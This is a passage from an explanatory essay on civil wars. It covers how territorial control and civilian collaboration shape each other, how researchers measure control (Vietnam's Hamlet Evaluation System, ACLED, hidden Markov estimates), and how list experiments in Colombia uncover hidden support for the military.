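This game includes both sides of the older argument, since sympathy helps set the threshold and control determines whether the group has crossed it. In a village where 60 people have an r of 0.5 and 40 have an r of 2, all 100 would defect at control of 0.3, only the 40 more hostile people would at 0.5, and nobody would at 0.7. Collaboration with the group's rival falls as control rises, as Kalyvas predicts, and the last people still defecting are those with the strongest reasons to.

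The thresholds depend on some generous assumptions. If the chance of catching the right person were α² instead of α, the thresholds would rise from 0.33 and 0.67 to 0.58 and 0.82. The game also assumes that people who do not defect are safe, which Kalyvas and Kocher dispute. If staying loyal carried a 20 percent risk of death, the threshold for r = 0.5 would rise from 0.33 to 0.47. Finally, the game assumes that killing innocent people never raises r among the survivors, although revenge is a common reason for joining the other side.

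The model's main outcome is violence against civilians, not collaboration. A villager who keeps quiet and one who eagerly reports guerrillas both count as not defecting. Violence is also an unreliable guide to a group's power, because a weak group and a strong one might kill the same number of civilians. In *Military Empowerment and Civilian Targeting in Civil War*, which applies a model to Colombia, a group that grows stronger becomes more lethal but also wins over more civilians, which leaves it fewer opponents to kill.

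### When armed groups bargain over control

So far the level of control has been fixed. In Kikuta and colleagues' full model, a rival arrives and the group holding the territory offers to share control. If the rival accepts, they share the territory on those terms. If it refuses, they fight a costly battle and the winner takes complete control. The game with the civilians follows.

Opposing armed groups make arrangements with each other, often without discussing them. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, a government militia ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes at night. In Bosnia, United Nations peacekeepers intercepted a call in which a Muslim and a Serb commander discussed how much the Serbs would charge to shell the Croats.

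Kikuta and colleagues also cite figures for Africa from 2019 to 2023 from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED). Of the recorded transfers of territory, 34 percent were non-violent, 37 percent were captures by government force and 28 percent were captures by rebel force. ACLED calls a transfer non-violent when a government, a rebel group or an affiliate gains control of a location without a violent interaction with another group. This could mean that the sides made a deal or that the weaker side fled. The 34 percent is a rough figure because ACLED places these transfers in a category that it does not record systematically.

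Bargaining makes control endogenous because the groups take civilians into account when they decide how to divide it. Suppose the two sides have an even chance of winning a battle that would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, with s still at 0.4, c (the cost of killing innocent people) still at 0.1, and r at 2. The rival expects a payoff of 0.6 from fighting, so it will accept any deal that leaves the group in possession with control of 0.57 or less. Sharing control on those terms is worth 0.36 to that group and fighting is worth 0.2, so it shares control and kills suspected defectors. If c rises to 0.5, sharing is worth only 0.19, so the group fights. Afterwards one side has full control and neither side kills suspects.

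From the start, the group in one of these two places had less to lose by killing, which made it more willing both to share control and to kill. A researcher comparing the places would find killings under shared control and none under complete control, and might conclude that shared control caused the killings. Kikuta and colleagues call this a selection bias and argue that ordinary regressions overstate the effect of intermediate control on violence. In this example the bias exaggerates a real effect. Either group would kill at a control level of 0.57, but only the group with less to lose would kill at 0.4.

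Kikuta and colleagues tested how much this might matter using data on 12,532 South Vietnamese hamlets in the second half of 1969. Kalyvas and Kocher had found that the Vietcong's selective killings were most common where the Vietcong had strong but incomplete control. Kikuta's team had no measure of how well violence worked in each hamlet, so they asked how influential this factor would have to be to undermine the finding. If it explained as much of the variation in killings as contested control did, the pattern was no longer reliable. They think a factor that strong is likely, but they have not shown that it exists. They also warn that a factor that changes military strength may be a poor instrument for control, because it can also change how well violence works.

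The same equations can produce an even worse error about collaboration. Suppose two villages have the same even military balance, and c is still 0.1. In the very hostile village, where r is 2, the group in possession holds 0.57 and people defect. In the mildly hostile village, where r is 0.5, the rival expects no secret help, so it insists on a larger share of open control. That leaves the group in possession with only 0.40, which is still enough to deter everyone from defecting. Comparing the two villages would suggest that stronger control increases defection, although more control could only reduce defection within either village. Real commanders do not bargain this precisely, but if a rebel group will settle for less territory where it has good informers, maps of control will partly reflect where those informers are.

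Kikuta and colleagues use Sri Lanka to illustrate why a government might refuse to share control. Under a 2002 ceasefire, the government let the Tamil Tigers, the separatist insurgents, travel in areas it held. The Tigers used this access to recruit helpers, including a gardener in the capital who worked next door to the foreign minister, Lakshman Kadirgamar. They threatened him with drastic consequences if he refused. The gardener helped them copy a key and study the minister's habits, and in August 2005 Tiger gunmen shot Kadirgamar dead. The government arrested Tamils en masse, but the attacks continued. It returned to war in 2006 and took complete control in 2009.

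The case fits the idea that shared control can be worse for a government than fighting. But a split in the Tigers and the 2004 tsunami had weakened them, so the government may simply have seen a chance to win. Kikuta and colleagues reply that the government waited nearly two years after both events.

### Information as the source of control

Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, built a model of the war in Iraq in which collaboration comes first. The government and its American allies have far more firepower than the insurgents and can stop any attack they know about in advance, so what they need from civilians is information. The probability that the government controls an area is:

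P = h(m) × i

Here m is military effort, h(m) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with m, and i is how much information the community shares, also between 0 and 1. Because h(m) and i are multiplied, military effort achieves nothing without information. Control has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the literature. The government controls an area if insurgent attacks there fail. Government troops may therefore be present in an area that the insurgents control.

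The community compares life under the two sides. Under government control it receives services worth g, but suffers a loss n to the extent that it prefers the insurgents. Under insurgent control it suffers harm v from insurgent violence. It informs if g − n > −v, that is, if n < g + v.

Suppose n is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. With g = 2 and v = 3, the community informs if n is below g + v = 5, which has a 50 percent chance. If h(m) is 0.6, the government's chance of control is 30 percent. Improving services to g = 4 raises the chance of informing to 70 percent and the chance of control to 42 percent. The insurgents should respond by attacking less, since violence makes people more willing to inform on them. If v falls to 2, the chance of control falls to 36 percent. The government gains less control than it would have if violence had stayed the same, but it also faces less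 violence.

The condition for informing, n < g + v, does not contain m, so a stronger army makes each tip more useful but does not make anybody more willing to give one. This is almost the opposite of the Fearon–Kalyvas game, where people stop helping the rival because the group in control is likely to catch them. The models differ mainly because Berman and colleagues assume tips are anonymous, which means the insurgents cannot find informers and informers do not need the army's protection. That assumption may be reasonable for someone with a telephone in a large city, but it is much less reasonable in a hamlet where the neighbours notice who walks to the army post. Which model fits a war better therefore depends partly on how easily people can inform in secret.

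Control still influences the community's decision in one way, because people receive the services only if the government ends up in control. Without a condition like this, a village could use a new clinic and keep protecting the insurgents. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who ran small aid projects in Afghanistan, 61 percent said they would halt a project if local support for anti-government forces increased. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that their main prediction, that services reduce violence, would fail if all services were unconditional.

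The Iraqi data from Berman and colleagues also contain a real example of the error in the last row of the first table. They compared attacks with spending on small reconstruction projects in 104 districts, using six-month periods between 2004 and 2008. Commanders had spent more in violent districts, so a simple comparison made aid appear to cause violence, with each additional dollar per resident going with about 0.021 more attacks per 1,000 people. When they looked at changes within each district instead, an additional dollar went with about 0.01 fewer attacks.

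Looking at changes removes the influence of lasting differences between districts, such as their religious make-up, but not of other things that changed along with spending. If extra troops arrived with the money, they may have caused some of the effect attributed to it. The data cover attacks but not information or control, so they are consistent with the proposed chain from services to tips to control but don't show its middle steps.

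### Tipping points

Feedback between control and collaboration often levels off. In the two-equation example with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, suppose a new battalion adds one unit of control. This adds 0.4 units of collaboration, which add 0.2 units of control, which add 0.08 units of collaboration, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last because a times b is 0.2, which is less than 1. In total, control rises by 1.25 units and collaboration by 0.5.

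If a times b is greater than 1, each round is larger than the one before, and the process continues until one side has nearly everything. A small early advantage can then decide the outcome.

The two versions of the model in *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* illustrate the difference. Suppose each side can take over areas that favour it twice as fast as its opponent can take them back. If loyalties are fixed, a side supported by 50 percent of the population ends up controlling 50 percent of it. With 60 percent support it controls 80 percent, and with more than two thirds it controls everyone. Between one third and two thirds support, each extra percentage point adds three points of control. The armies' initial sizes don't affect the result, as long as each side begins with a foothold among its own supporters.

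In the other version, civilians are opportunists, and each side's share of support drifts towards the share of the population it controls. Each point of control eventually brings one point of support, and each point of support brings three points of control, so the product of the two effects is 3. Suppose loyalties shift slowly and one side begins with 52 percent support, which gives it control of 56 percent of the population. Its support then rises to 56 percent, which raises its control to 68 percent. Once its support reaches 68 percent, it wins everything. A side that began with 48 percent would lose everything by the same steps. A stalemate at 50 percent is possible in theory, but any disturbance, however small, would end it.

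Real populations contain both opportunists and people with firm loyalties. Suppose 80 percent of people never change sides, and 52 percent of that group favour the government. The other 20 percent are opportunists, who divide in proportion to control. The government then levels off at about 54 percent support and 62 percent control. With these numbers, a runaway victory requires more than a third of the population to be opportunists. This suggests that stalemates should be more common in wars between ethnic communities, where Biddle expects few uncommitted people, and sudden collapses more common in wars with a large uncommitted public.

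*Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* had no reliable data to test any of this. In June 2011, assuming fixed loyalties, it gave a long stalemate as the most likely outcome in Libya. The rebels took Tripoli that August. Opportunists changing sides could explain the mistake, but so could more effective NATO support than expected.

A small advantage can also be decisive when control never changes. In *An Epidemic Model of Violence and Public Support in Civil War* (Zhukov 2013), support spreads like an infection, as each side's supporters recruit neutral civilians through personal contact. If a side's supporters each recruit fewer than one person on average, its support dies out. If both sides exceed that threshold, the one with the higher recruitment rate eventually takes all the support. Control matters because it determines how well each side can punish its enemies without hitting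 bystanders.

Suppose both sides punish heavily, control is split 55 to 45, and civilians move away from the side that harms them more. With a low rate of natural deaths (0.05 in the model's units), each supporter of the side with more control recruits nearly 50 percent more people than each supporter of the other side, and the side with more control ends up with all the support. But if frightened civilians join whichever side harms them more, the side that punishes less accurately wins. The direction of the effect in Zhukov's model therefore depends on how people react to being hurt, which is hard to know in advance.

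In a later model, from *One-Sided Violence* (Zhukov 2026), that reaction depends on how precise the violence is. If a group mostly hits people who help its enemy, civilians can protect themselves by cooperating with it. If it hits people more or less at random, cooperation offers no protection and they turn to the other side. Groups with foreign recruits, money from natural resources or troops from elsewhere may not care about losing civilian support, because they can manage without local help. Zhukov reached a similar result in another model. A government with only local resources could not win a monopoly of force unless it carried out more selective violence than the rebels, but one with outside resources could win without that advantage.

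Outside resources weaken the effect of collaboration on control, which is b in the two equations. This makes a runaway victory less likely and simple comparisons more accurate. If a is 0.4 and outside funding cuts b from 0.5 to 0.1, the slope falls from 0.72 to about 0.50, much closer to the true effect of 0.4. The improvement would disappear if the outside army chose its positions according to local loyalties.

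Where tipping points exist, the final map of a war is poor evidence of what people wanted at the beginning. Two districts might start with 52 and 48 percent support for the government and end up entirely on opposite sides. A historian looking for a deep difference between them would find none, and might explain the outcome by a trivial one. Brovkin's inference from the speed of conquest in Russia has the same problem, because an army with only a slight lead could take a large territory quickly once people began to side with the likely winner.

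## Measuring who controls a place

The models above treat control as known, but researchers have to estimate it from army officers' assessments, archives or news reports, all of which contain errors. Random errors make control's effect on collaboration look smaller than it is. Errors that depend on how civilians behave are worse, because they can make control appear to affect collaboration when it doesn't.

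### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The best-documented measure is the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES), which the United States introduced in South Vietnam in January 1967. Each month, the American adviser in every district graded each hamlet from A (completely pacified) to E, with a separate label for hamlets under Vietcong control. The grade covered military, political, economic and social conditions.

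Advisers knew many of these hamlets only second-hand. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, questioned advisers in 40 districts for the US Army. Nine in ten listed their own knowledge among their sources, three quarters listed the South Vietnamese district chief, and about a third listed district intelligence officers. Of the 11 advisers who considered their district insecure, 7 visited fewer than 60 percent of its hamlets, compared with 3 of the 14 who considered theirs highly secure. Advisers therefore relied most on second-hand reports when grading hamlets where the government's control was weakest.

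To check the grades, Vietnamese students interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets, and analysts converted the answers into grades. The advisers' grades correlated at 0.35 with those based on hamlet chiefs' answers and at only 0.07 with those based on residents' answers. Advisers came within one letter grade of the residents in 69 percent of hamlets, compared with 67 percent expected by chance. On security, which is closest to control, the correlation with the chiefs was 0.53. Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was reasonably reliable for following security trends, but that some of its items were questionable for judging a single hamlet.

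The correlation of 0.53 may overstate the system's accuracy, because 45 percent of advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources. But the interviewers could not safely enter the least controlled hamlets, and leaving out one end of a scale usually lowers a correlation. If 0.53 is about right, and both sets of grades contain equal and unrelated random errors, nearly half the variation in the advisers' grades is noise. A true effect of 0.40 for control on collaboration would then be estimated at about 0.21.

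In July 1969 a revised system replaced the adviser's overall judgement with 169 monthly and quarterly questions. Advisers and their subordinates answered them together with South Vietnamese officials, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, describe how a computer turned the answers into a score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure):

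1. Most of the questions belonged to one of 19 groups, called submodels. In each submodel, the computer began by treating the five grades from A to E as equally likely.
2. It had a table showing how probable each answer was in a hamlet of each grade. After every answer, it used Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to update the five probabilities.
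3. It counted an A as 5 points and an E as 1, averaged the points using the final probabilities as weights, and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.
4. It merged the 19 rounded scores two or three at a time until one remained. When it merged two, it took their average and rounded down.

The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose no enemy troops entered a hamlet that month, an answer with a probability of 0.9 if the hamlet is grade A, 0.7 if B, 0.3 if C, 0.1 if D and zero if E. These add up to 2, so dividing each by 2 gives new grade probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 and zero. The score is 4.2, which rounds to 4. If the government's hamlet chief is also present day and night, an answer with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and zero for the same grades, the score rises to 4.6, which rounds to 5.

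This calculation treats the second answer as independent evidence. If chiefs stay overnight in exactly the hamlets that enemy troops leave alone, the second answer adds no information and the score should have stayed at 4.2.

The real probabilities were little better than guesses. For one submodel, the designers surveyed military field officers, dropped the most extreme of their widely varying estimates, and averaged the rest. The rules for merging scores also changed between 1970 and 1971 to give economic conditions less weight, so a hamlet's score could change even if conditions there stayed the same. Dell and Querubin nevertheless report that large changes in the score correlated strongly with changes in security. Small differences in the score mean much less, and some later studies use the fact that rounding gave nearly identical hamlets different scores.

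The revised data also have a gap at one end of the scale, because advisers collected no answers for hamlets under Vietcong control. These hamlets account for about 3 percent of the monthly observations.

Advisers may also have exaggerated their progress. David Donovan, who saw the system at work during his tour, wrote in a memoir that advisers rushed the job or delegated it, and inflated their answers over time. Dell and Querubin reply that scores tended to get worse over the period they studied. The earlier reliability study also found no upward drift during advisers' tours. But its advisers were more optimistic overall than its other sources, mainly about economic and social development, and such a constant bias would not show up as a trend.

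### Intelligence ratings, archives and expert judgement

An army's intelligence staff can also grade villages directly, using agents, prisoners and patrol reports. Such ratings date from the war and cover places no researcher could visit, but their accuracy depends on whether residents inform. Suppose two villages each hide five insurgents. A resident of one informs the army, which grades that village as infiltrated, while nobody in the other talks and the army grades it as secure. A researcher comparing the two would find more informing where the government's control appeared weaker, although the insurgents were equally strong in both.

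Officers may also skew the ratings they give if their careers depend on the results. Pool and colleagues recommended judging advisers on candour and accuracy instead of progress. American planners used hamlet scores when choosing where to bomb, so a rating could change the conditions it was meant to record.

Researchers working after a war can grade villages themselves. Kalyvas did this for part of Greece using historical records and interviews. He later described measuring control as difficult and laborious, which is one reason such studies usually cover a small area. Researchers can compare several accounts of the same village this way. But a coder who knows that a village sent 40 men to the rebels may grade it as rebel-held for that reason, so it is safer if the person grading control does not know how the villagers behaved.

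Expert coding covers more wars in less detail. The Non-State Actors in Armed Conflict Dataset records whether each rebel group controlled territory and how effectively, but only for the group as a whole, so researchers can't use it to compare villages or track changes in control over time. Some researchers use a place's distance from the capital as a substitute for control. This distance varies between places, but it stays the same when control changes.

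### Event data

Event datasets such as ACLED use news and other reports to record when and where one side captured a town or set up a base. They cover many wars, but they record changes in control rather than who holds a place between those changes. A district with no recorded events could be securely held by the government or the rebels, or it could be too remote for reporters to reach.

Attack counts do not reliably show who controls a place. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas 2011) points out that insurgents may attack rarely in a place because they have no need to or because they cannot get in. Frequent attacks could mean that an insurgency is gaining strength or losing it. Violence does not reliably identify contested places either. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher 2009) measured control with Hamlet Evaluation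 System (HES) scores and found that violence against civilians was less common in the most contested areas.

Coders can establish who held a place after each battle by rereading the reports of it, as Tao and colleagues did for Liberia in 2016, but this takes a lot of work. In *Territorial control in civil wars*, Anders (2020) offers a method that takes less work and relies on the kind of violence instead of the amount.

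### Inferring control from rebel tactics

Anders assumes that rebels prefer ambushes and small battles to terrorism, because terrorism may alienate civilians and does not win territory. Where rebels are too weak to fight openly, they turn to bombings and assassinations. Where either side has full control, there should be little violence. Anders cannot observe the level of control directly, so she infers it from the mix of tactics using a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the chance of each level of control this month depends only on the level last month.

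The method in Anders's 2019 working paper divides a country into hexagonal cells about 28 kilometres across and measures each cell's exposure to terrorism and to conventional fighting every month. An event counts almost fully for a cell centred 10 kilometres away, half at 20 kilometres and not at all at 30. Its influence also fades over about five months. The model then puts each cell in one of four categories each month, according to which tactic was more prominent relative to its usual level in the country.

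The next step is to specify the probability of each category at each level of control. Anders based these probabilities on theory because there was too little detailed data on control to estimate them.

| True level of control | Little violence | Similar amounts of both | More terrorism | More conventional fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rebel control | 0.600 | 0.175 | 0.050 | 0.175 |
| Contested, closer to rebels | 0.050 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.600 |
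| Highly contested | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Contested, closer to government | 0.050 | 0.175 | 0.600 | 0.175 |
| Full government control | 0.600 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.050 |

The model also uses the monthly probabilities of moving from each level of control to each of the others. Anders adapted these from the changes Kalyvas recorded in Greece. Finally, an algorithm finds the sequence of levels that best explains a cell's whole history.

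Suppose a cell has mostly conventional fighting in its first month and no violence in its second. A quiet month is equally likely under full control by either side, so the estimate depends on the first month. In the most likely sequence ending in full rebel control, the cell was contested but closer to the rebels, who then took it over. Its probability is 0.2 (the starting chance of any level of control) × 0.6 (the chance of mostly conventional fighting) × 0.25 (the chance of moving to full rebel control) × 0.6 (the chance of a quiet month), or 0.018. The most likely sequence ending in full government control has a probability of 0.2 × 0.175 × 0.625 × 0.6, or 0.013. The model's estimate is therefore rebel control, by a narrow margin. If the first month had seen mostly terrorism, the estimate would have been government control, by more than eight to one.

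The model works poorly for places that are always quiet. In Anders's figures, a cell under full government control has a 37.5 percent chance of staying that way for another month, compared with 25 percent for a cell under full rebel control. After ten quiet months with no other information, unbroken government control is therefore about 38 times as likely as unbroken rebel control, so a rebel stronghold that nobody attacks will look like government territory. Anders acknowledges that the estimates for Colombia probably understate the control of the FARC, the country's main rebel group, in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

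Quiet contested places are also a problem, because the table assigns contested places only a 5 percent chance of a quiet month. If contested areas elsewhere are as calm as the Vietnamese data suggest, the model will sometimes misclassify a stand-off as full control. The comparison is loose because the Vietnamese figures count violence against civilians but not battles.

Anders tested the estimates in two countries. In Colombia, the FARC had restricted logging in its strongholds, so deforestation should have risen where it gave up control after the 2016 peace agreement. Where control shifted one level towards the government, the predicted chance of deforestation rose from 5.6 to 9.1 percent, which supports the model indirectly. In Nigeria, the estimates were compared with a separate measure built from ACLED events, and the yearly correlations were between 0.21 and 0.35. The estimates captured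 the Islamist group Boko Haram's loss of territory in 2015 and 2016, but seemed to overstate full rebel control and understate contested control. The ACLED measure was also rough, because it assumed that the government held any cell with no violence for six months.

The method is useful for following broad changes across a country, but its cells are too large to compare neighbouring villages. It suits only wars in which the rebels are much weaker than the state.

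### When the measure already contains collaboration

Many measures of control count civilians' behaviour as evidence. The revised HES included questions about whether the government collected taxes systematically and how many households had a member active in the local self-defence force. Paying taxes and joining a militia are forms of collaboration, so if they raise a hamlet's control score, control and collaboration will correlate even if neither affects the other.

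Suppose a researcher rates control in each of 100 villages by adding one point if the village has a garrison and one point if its people inform on insurgents. Suppose also that garrisons have no effect on informing.

| Garrison | People inform | Number of villages | Control rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 25 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 25 | 1 |
| No | No | 25 | 0 |

Suppose a control rating adds up two unrelated items that vary equally, and one of them is whether people inform. People then inform in none of the villages rated 0, half of those rated 1 and all of those rated 2. The correlation between control and informing is 0.71, entirely because informing is counted in both measures. Adding more unrelated items to the rating lowers the correlation but does not remove it. With k such items, the correlation is 1 divided by the square root of k, so with ten items it is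 still 0.32.

Kalyvas's definition of government control includes safe movement by officials, which can depend on what civilians do. A tax collector may be safe because soldiers guard the road, or because villagers refuse to tell the insurgents when he is coming. In the second case, the control rating already reflects the villagers' silence.

Anders's method has a related weakness because it relies partly on the assumption that rebels avoid terrorism where they want civilians' help. If rebels also avoid terrorism in friendly districts that the government firmly controls, the method may overstate rebel control there. A later study comparing these estimates with civilian sympathy for the rebels would then find a correlation partly because that sympathy had raised the estimates.

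The best check is to rebuild the rating using only the items about armed presence, such as where troops sleep, how often they patrol and how quickly reinforcements arrive. In the 100 villages, the rating would then depend only on whether there was a garrison, and people would inform in half the villages with a garrison and half of those without. Researchers can do this with the HES because the original answers survive on computer tapes.

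Using separate sources for control and collaboration also helps. If the same adviser reports on both, a friendly reception in the village may influence every answer. Police records of tips would be better, provided the police did not also supply the control rating.

A rating that leaves out civilian behaviour can be wrong about who runs a village, because armed presence alone is not control. Researchers should therefore report results both with and without civilian behaviour in the rating. If the correlation appears only when civilian behaviour is included, that result may have been circular, or the narrower rating may be too crude to detect a real effect. A correlation that remains with the narrower rating is not circular in this way, but it could still reflect reverse causation.

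### Control of territory and control of people

All of these measures rate places, although armed groups often care more about controlling people, who can move. Staniland (2022), in *Rethinking "Control" in civil wars*, highlights Bahiss and colleagues' argument, based on Afghanistan, that territorial markers of control tend to mislead. Jentzsch and Steele (2023), in *Social Control in Civil Wars*, propose measuring territorial control, which is access to land and its resources, separately from social control, which is access to people and their resources. A group needs both to be sovereign in a place, but it may have only one.

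A group that holds a smuggling route through empty country controls territory but no people. A group can also have power over people without holding the territory where they live. Before they took over Afghanistan in August 2021, the Taliban collected taxes in places they did not hold. Kalyvas, citing research by Gonzalo Vargas, recounts that paramilitaries in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja could pick out individual victims even in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas almost controlled, mainly because guerrilla defectors gave them information.

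This distinction changes who counts as a defector. Suppose the government holds every post in a district of 1,000 adults, but insurgents can reach 600 of them at home and force them to pay. Those 600 may be paying because the insurgents can punish them. If control is measured from a territorial map, however, they count as defecting under firm government control, which looks like strong evidence that control does not shape behaviour.

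Armed groups also try to keep people within reach. During Mozambique's civil war, government forces leaving a town tried to take its inhabitants with them. RENAMO threatened to kill anyone who left and made people live in rings around its bases. In Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers issued short-term travel permits, and if someone did not return, their relatives risked being kidnapped or recruited. Weber, who used manual coding and machine learning to produce monthly data on control, argues that displacement itself changes the local balance between rulers and challengers. Researchers therefore need to record who arrived and who left, as well as which group holds the village.

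Jentzsch and Steele describe two routes to sovereignty. A group may take territory first and then gain access to its people, as in Kalyvas's theory. Or it may build ties with people first and use them to take territory. The Taliban's tax system may have helped them do this, and a former FARC commander told the researchers, "If you control the population, you have a chance of controlling the territory." The second route resembles the case for support coming first, except that the people need not sympathize with the group.

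Measures of social control are even more likely to be circular than measures of territorial control. Jentzsch and Steele define social control by access to people's resources and say that it depends on those people's compliance, so a researcher who measures it by counting taxpayers is measuring collaboration. To test whether social control produces collaboration, researchers would have to measure a group's ability to reach people separately from what those people do, for example by whether the group has lists of residents, checkpoints on the roads out and agents who could punish someone who refused to pay.

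## Measuring what civilians want and what they do

Data on who controls an area, however accurate, do not show which side civilians prefer. Researchers can ask them, but people under armed rule have to consider who might hear their answers. Out of fear or social pressure, many engage in preference falsification, which means stating or acting out a preference they do not hold.

### Why direct questions fail under armed rule

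Before Nicaragua's 1990 election, most polls suggested that the former rebel leader who governed the country would win, but he lost. Matanock and García-Sánchez report in *How to Distinguish Supporters From Opponents in Counterinsurgency* that the poll closest to the result used a pen bearing the opposition party's initials. The pen may have reassured opposition voters that the interviewer was sympathetic. It may also have pressured government supporters, so one accurate forecast does not prove that the answers were honest.

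Falsification can make sympathy appear to vary with control when it does not. Suppose 40 of every 100 adults prefer the government in each of two villages, one with an army garrison and one under insurgent rule. In the garrisoned village, half of the other 60 tell an interviewer that they support the government, so 70 claim to support it. In the insurgent village, half of the 40 government supporters deny it, so only 20 admit to it. The survey shows a 50-point difference in support where there is none. One researcher might wrongly conclude that control won people over in these villages, and another that each side held the village where it was already popular.

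The same problem makes it hard to tell whether control has changed what people want or only what they do. If villagers start praising the army after a garrison arrives, asking them directly will not show whether they mean it, because praising the army to a stranger may itself be a way of complying.

People may also fear someone other than the group that rules them. Matanock and García-Sánchez (2018) point out in *Does Counterinsurgent Success Match Social Support?* that surveys in Afghanistan found over 90 percent support for the armed forces year after year, with little difference between regions, although the war was going badly in some of them. If people everywhere suspect that a survey is connected to the government, they may all give the government's preferred answer. Their false answers then hide a real relationship between control and sympathy.

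Interviews in a war zone are rarely private. In the survey of Afghan villages for *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Imai and Blair 2011), an average of three people besides the interviewer were present at each interview. The survey firm had negotiated access with village elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. Respondents who think aid depends on their answers have another reason not to answer candidly. Some interviewers avoid dangerous villages and invent the answers, a practice Afghans call "curb-squatting".

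### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how common a sensitive view is without any respondent revealing their own. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. Interviewers read one group three ordinary statements and ask how many each person supports, but not which ones. The other group hears the same three statements plus a sensitive one, such as a statement backing the insurgents.

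If people who hear three statements support 1.8 of them on average, and people who hear the same three plus a sensitive one support 2.1, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 percent of people support the sensitive statement. Someone who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether they support it, because they could mean any two of the four.

The calculation assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement does not change how they respond to the others. If one person in ten is so alarmed by the mention of the insurgents that they leave out an ordinary statement they would otherwise have counted, the average for the longer list falls from 2.1 to 2.0, and the estimate from 30 to 20 percent.

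The method also fails to hide the views of people who support every item on the list or none of them. Answering "four" reveals that a person supports the insurgents. Answering "zero" reveals that they reject the sensitive statement, which is risky if that statement favours the army and opposing the army is dangerous. Researchers try to prevent such answers by choosing ordinary statements that appeal to different people, so that hardly anyone accepts or rejects them all.

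### Support for the military in Colombia

For about a decade, polls had found that almost 70 percent of Colombians trusted the military, even though the army was struggling in areas where the FARC was strong. Matanock and García-Sánchez suspected that some respondents were hiding their views. In May 2010, a Colombian survey firm conducted 1,897 face-to-face interviews for them in 45 municipalities, with extra interviews in violent regions.

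The experiment included 1,423 of these people. Interviewers read 474 of them four proposals: a South American central bank, a special tax for neighbourhood parks, more influence for conservative ideology, and more freedom for the military "to defend the nation in the way they see fit". The other 949 heard only the first three, and 474 of them also answered a direct question about the military. All respondents had heard a required disclosure that agencies of the US government, an ally of Colombia's, would be able to see the anonymised data. The researchers used this disclosure to learn how people answer a survey with links to the state.

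When interviewers asked directly, 52.8 percent of respondents supported more freedom for the military. The list experiment's estimate was 31.3 percent. If that estimate is right and nobody was hiding support for the military, about three in ten of those who opposed giving it more freedom told interviewers they supported it.

The gap varied greatly between places:

| Municipalities | Support when asked directly (%) | Support by list experiment (%) | Gap (points) |
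|---|---|---|---|
| State control | 53.4 | 36.1 | 17.3 |
| Paramilitary control | 48.2 | 29.6 | 18.6 |
| Guerrilla control | 54.6 | 4.1 | 50.5 |
| No coca growing | 52.2 | 35.3 | 16.9 |
| Coca growing | 51.0 | 17.1 | 33.9 |
| No recent military operations | 51.8 | 24.8 | 27.0 |
| Recent military operations | 52.0 | 48.2 | 3.8 |

In the list experiment, support for the military was 32 points lower under guerrilla control than under state control. The direct answers showed no such difference, so a researcher who had only those might conclude that sympathy had nothing to do with who controlled a place.

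Colombians under guerrilla control seem to have exaggerated their support for the guerrillas' enemy, which is the reverse of the error in the two invented villages. They probably worried more about the army learning their views than the guerrillas. The guerrillas dominated these municipalities but could not keep the army out, and soldiers tended to regard the residents as hostile. One officer who had served in one recalled telling his men that they had to hate the civilians there.

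The figure of 4.1 percent is very imprecise. Only about a tenth of the sample lived in guerrilla-controlled municipalities, so probably no more than about 45 people there heard the longer list. The usual margin of error is about 26 points, so true support for the military could have been as high as 30 percent. The 32-point difference from state-controlled municipalities has a margin of about 29 points, so it is probably real but could be much smaller than 32 points. List experiments are generally imprecise because differences in opinion about the ordinary statements add noise. For the country as a whole, this experiment would have needed about 6,500 people to match the precision of the 474 direct answers.

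People might also lose count when a list is longer, which would lower the estimate even if nobody falsified their answers. Matanock and García-Sánchez checked for this with a list about whether violence against the armed forces was justified. The list estimate was 8.8 percent, compared with 7.1 percent from a direct question, so longer lists did not always produce lower figures.

The results do not show whether control or sympathy came first. The guerrillas may have gained control where people already disliked the army. They may also have won people over after they arrived, since in some places they sponsored peasant associations and lent people money to start businesses. Coca could be a confounder, because growers have reason to resent the soldiers who destroy their crops and to welcome guerrillas who protect the trade. Some of the army's supporters may also have left guerrilla areas. Spokojny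 says in *Measuring Social Support During Counterinsurgency in Colombia* that the findings bolster the theory that popular support helps governments defeat insurgents. The findings do show that support and control tend to go together, as that theory predicts, but a single survey cannot show that one produced the other.

The figures for military operations are just as ambiguous. Matanock and García-Sánchez interpret the high support in these municipalities as a sign that people in contested places back the side they expect to win. If so, the army's advance changed what people privately said they wanted, not only how they behaved. But commanders may have chosen to operate where residents already favoured the army and were willing to help it.

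By February 2010, army units had killed civilians and falsely labelled them guerrillas, so someone who preferred the government to the FARC might still have thought that the army needed less freedom. Low support for the military on this question therefore does not show sympathy for the FARC. The researchers tried to measure such sympathy with a separate list experiment, but adding the FARC to the list seems to have changed how people responded to the other statements.

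### Endorsement experiments and the war in Afghanistan

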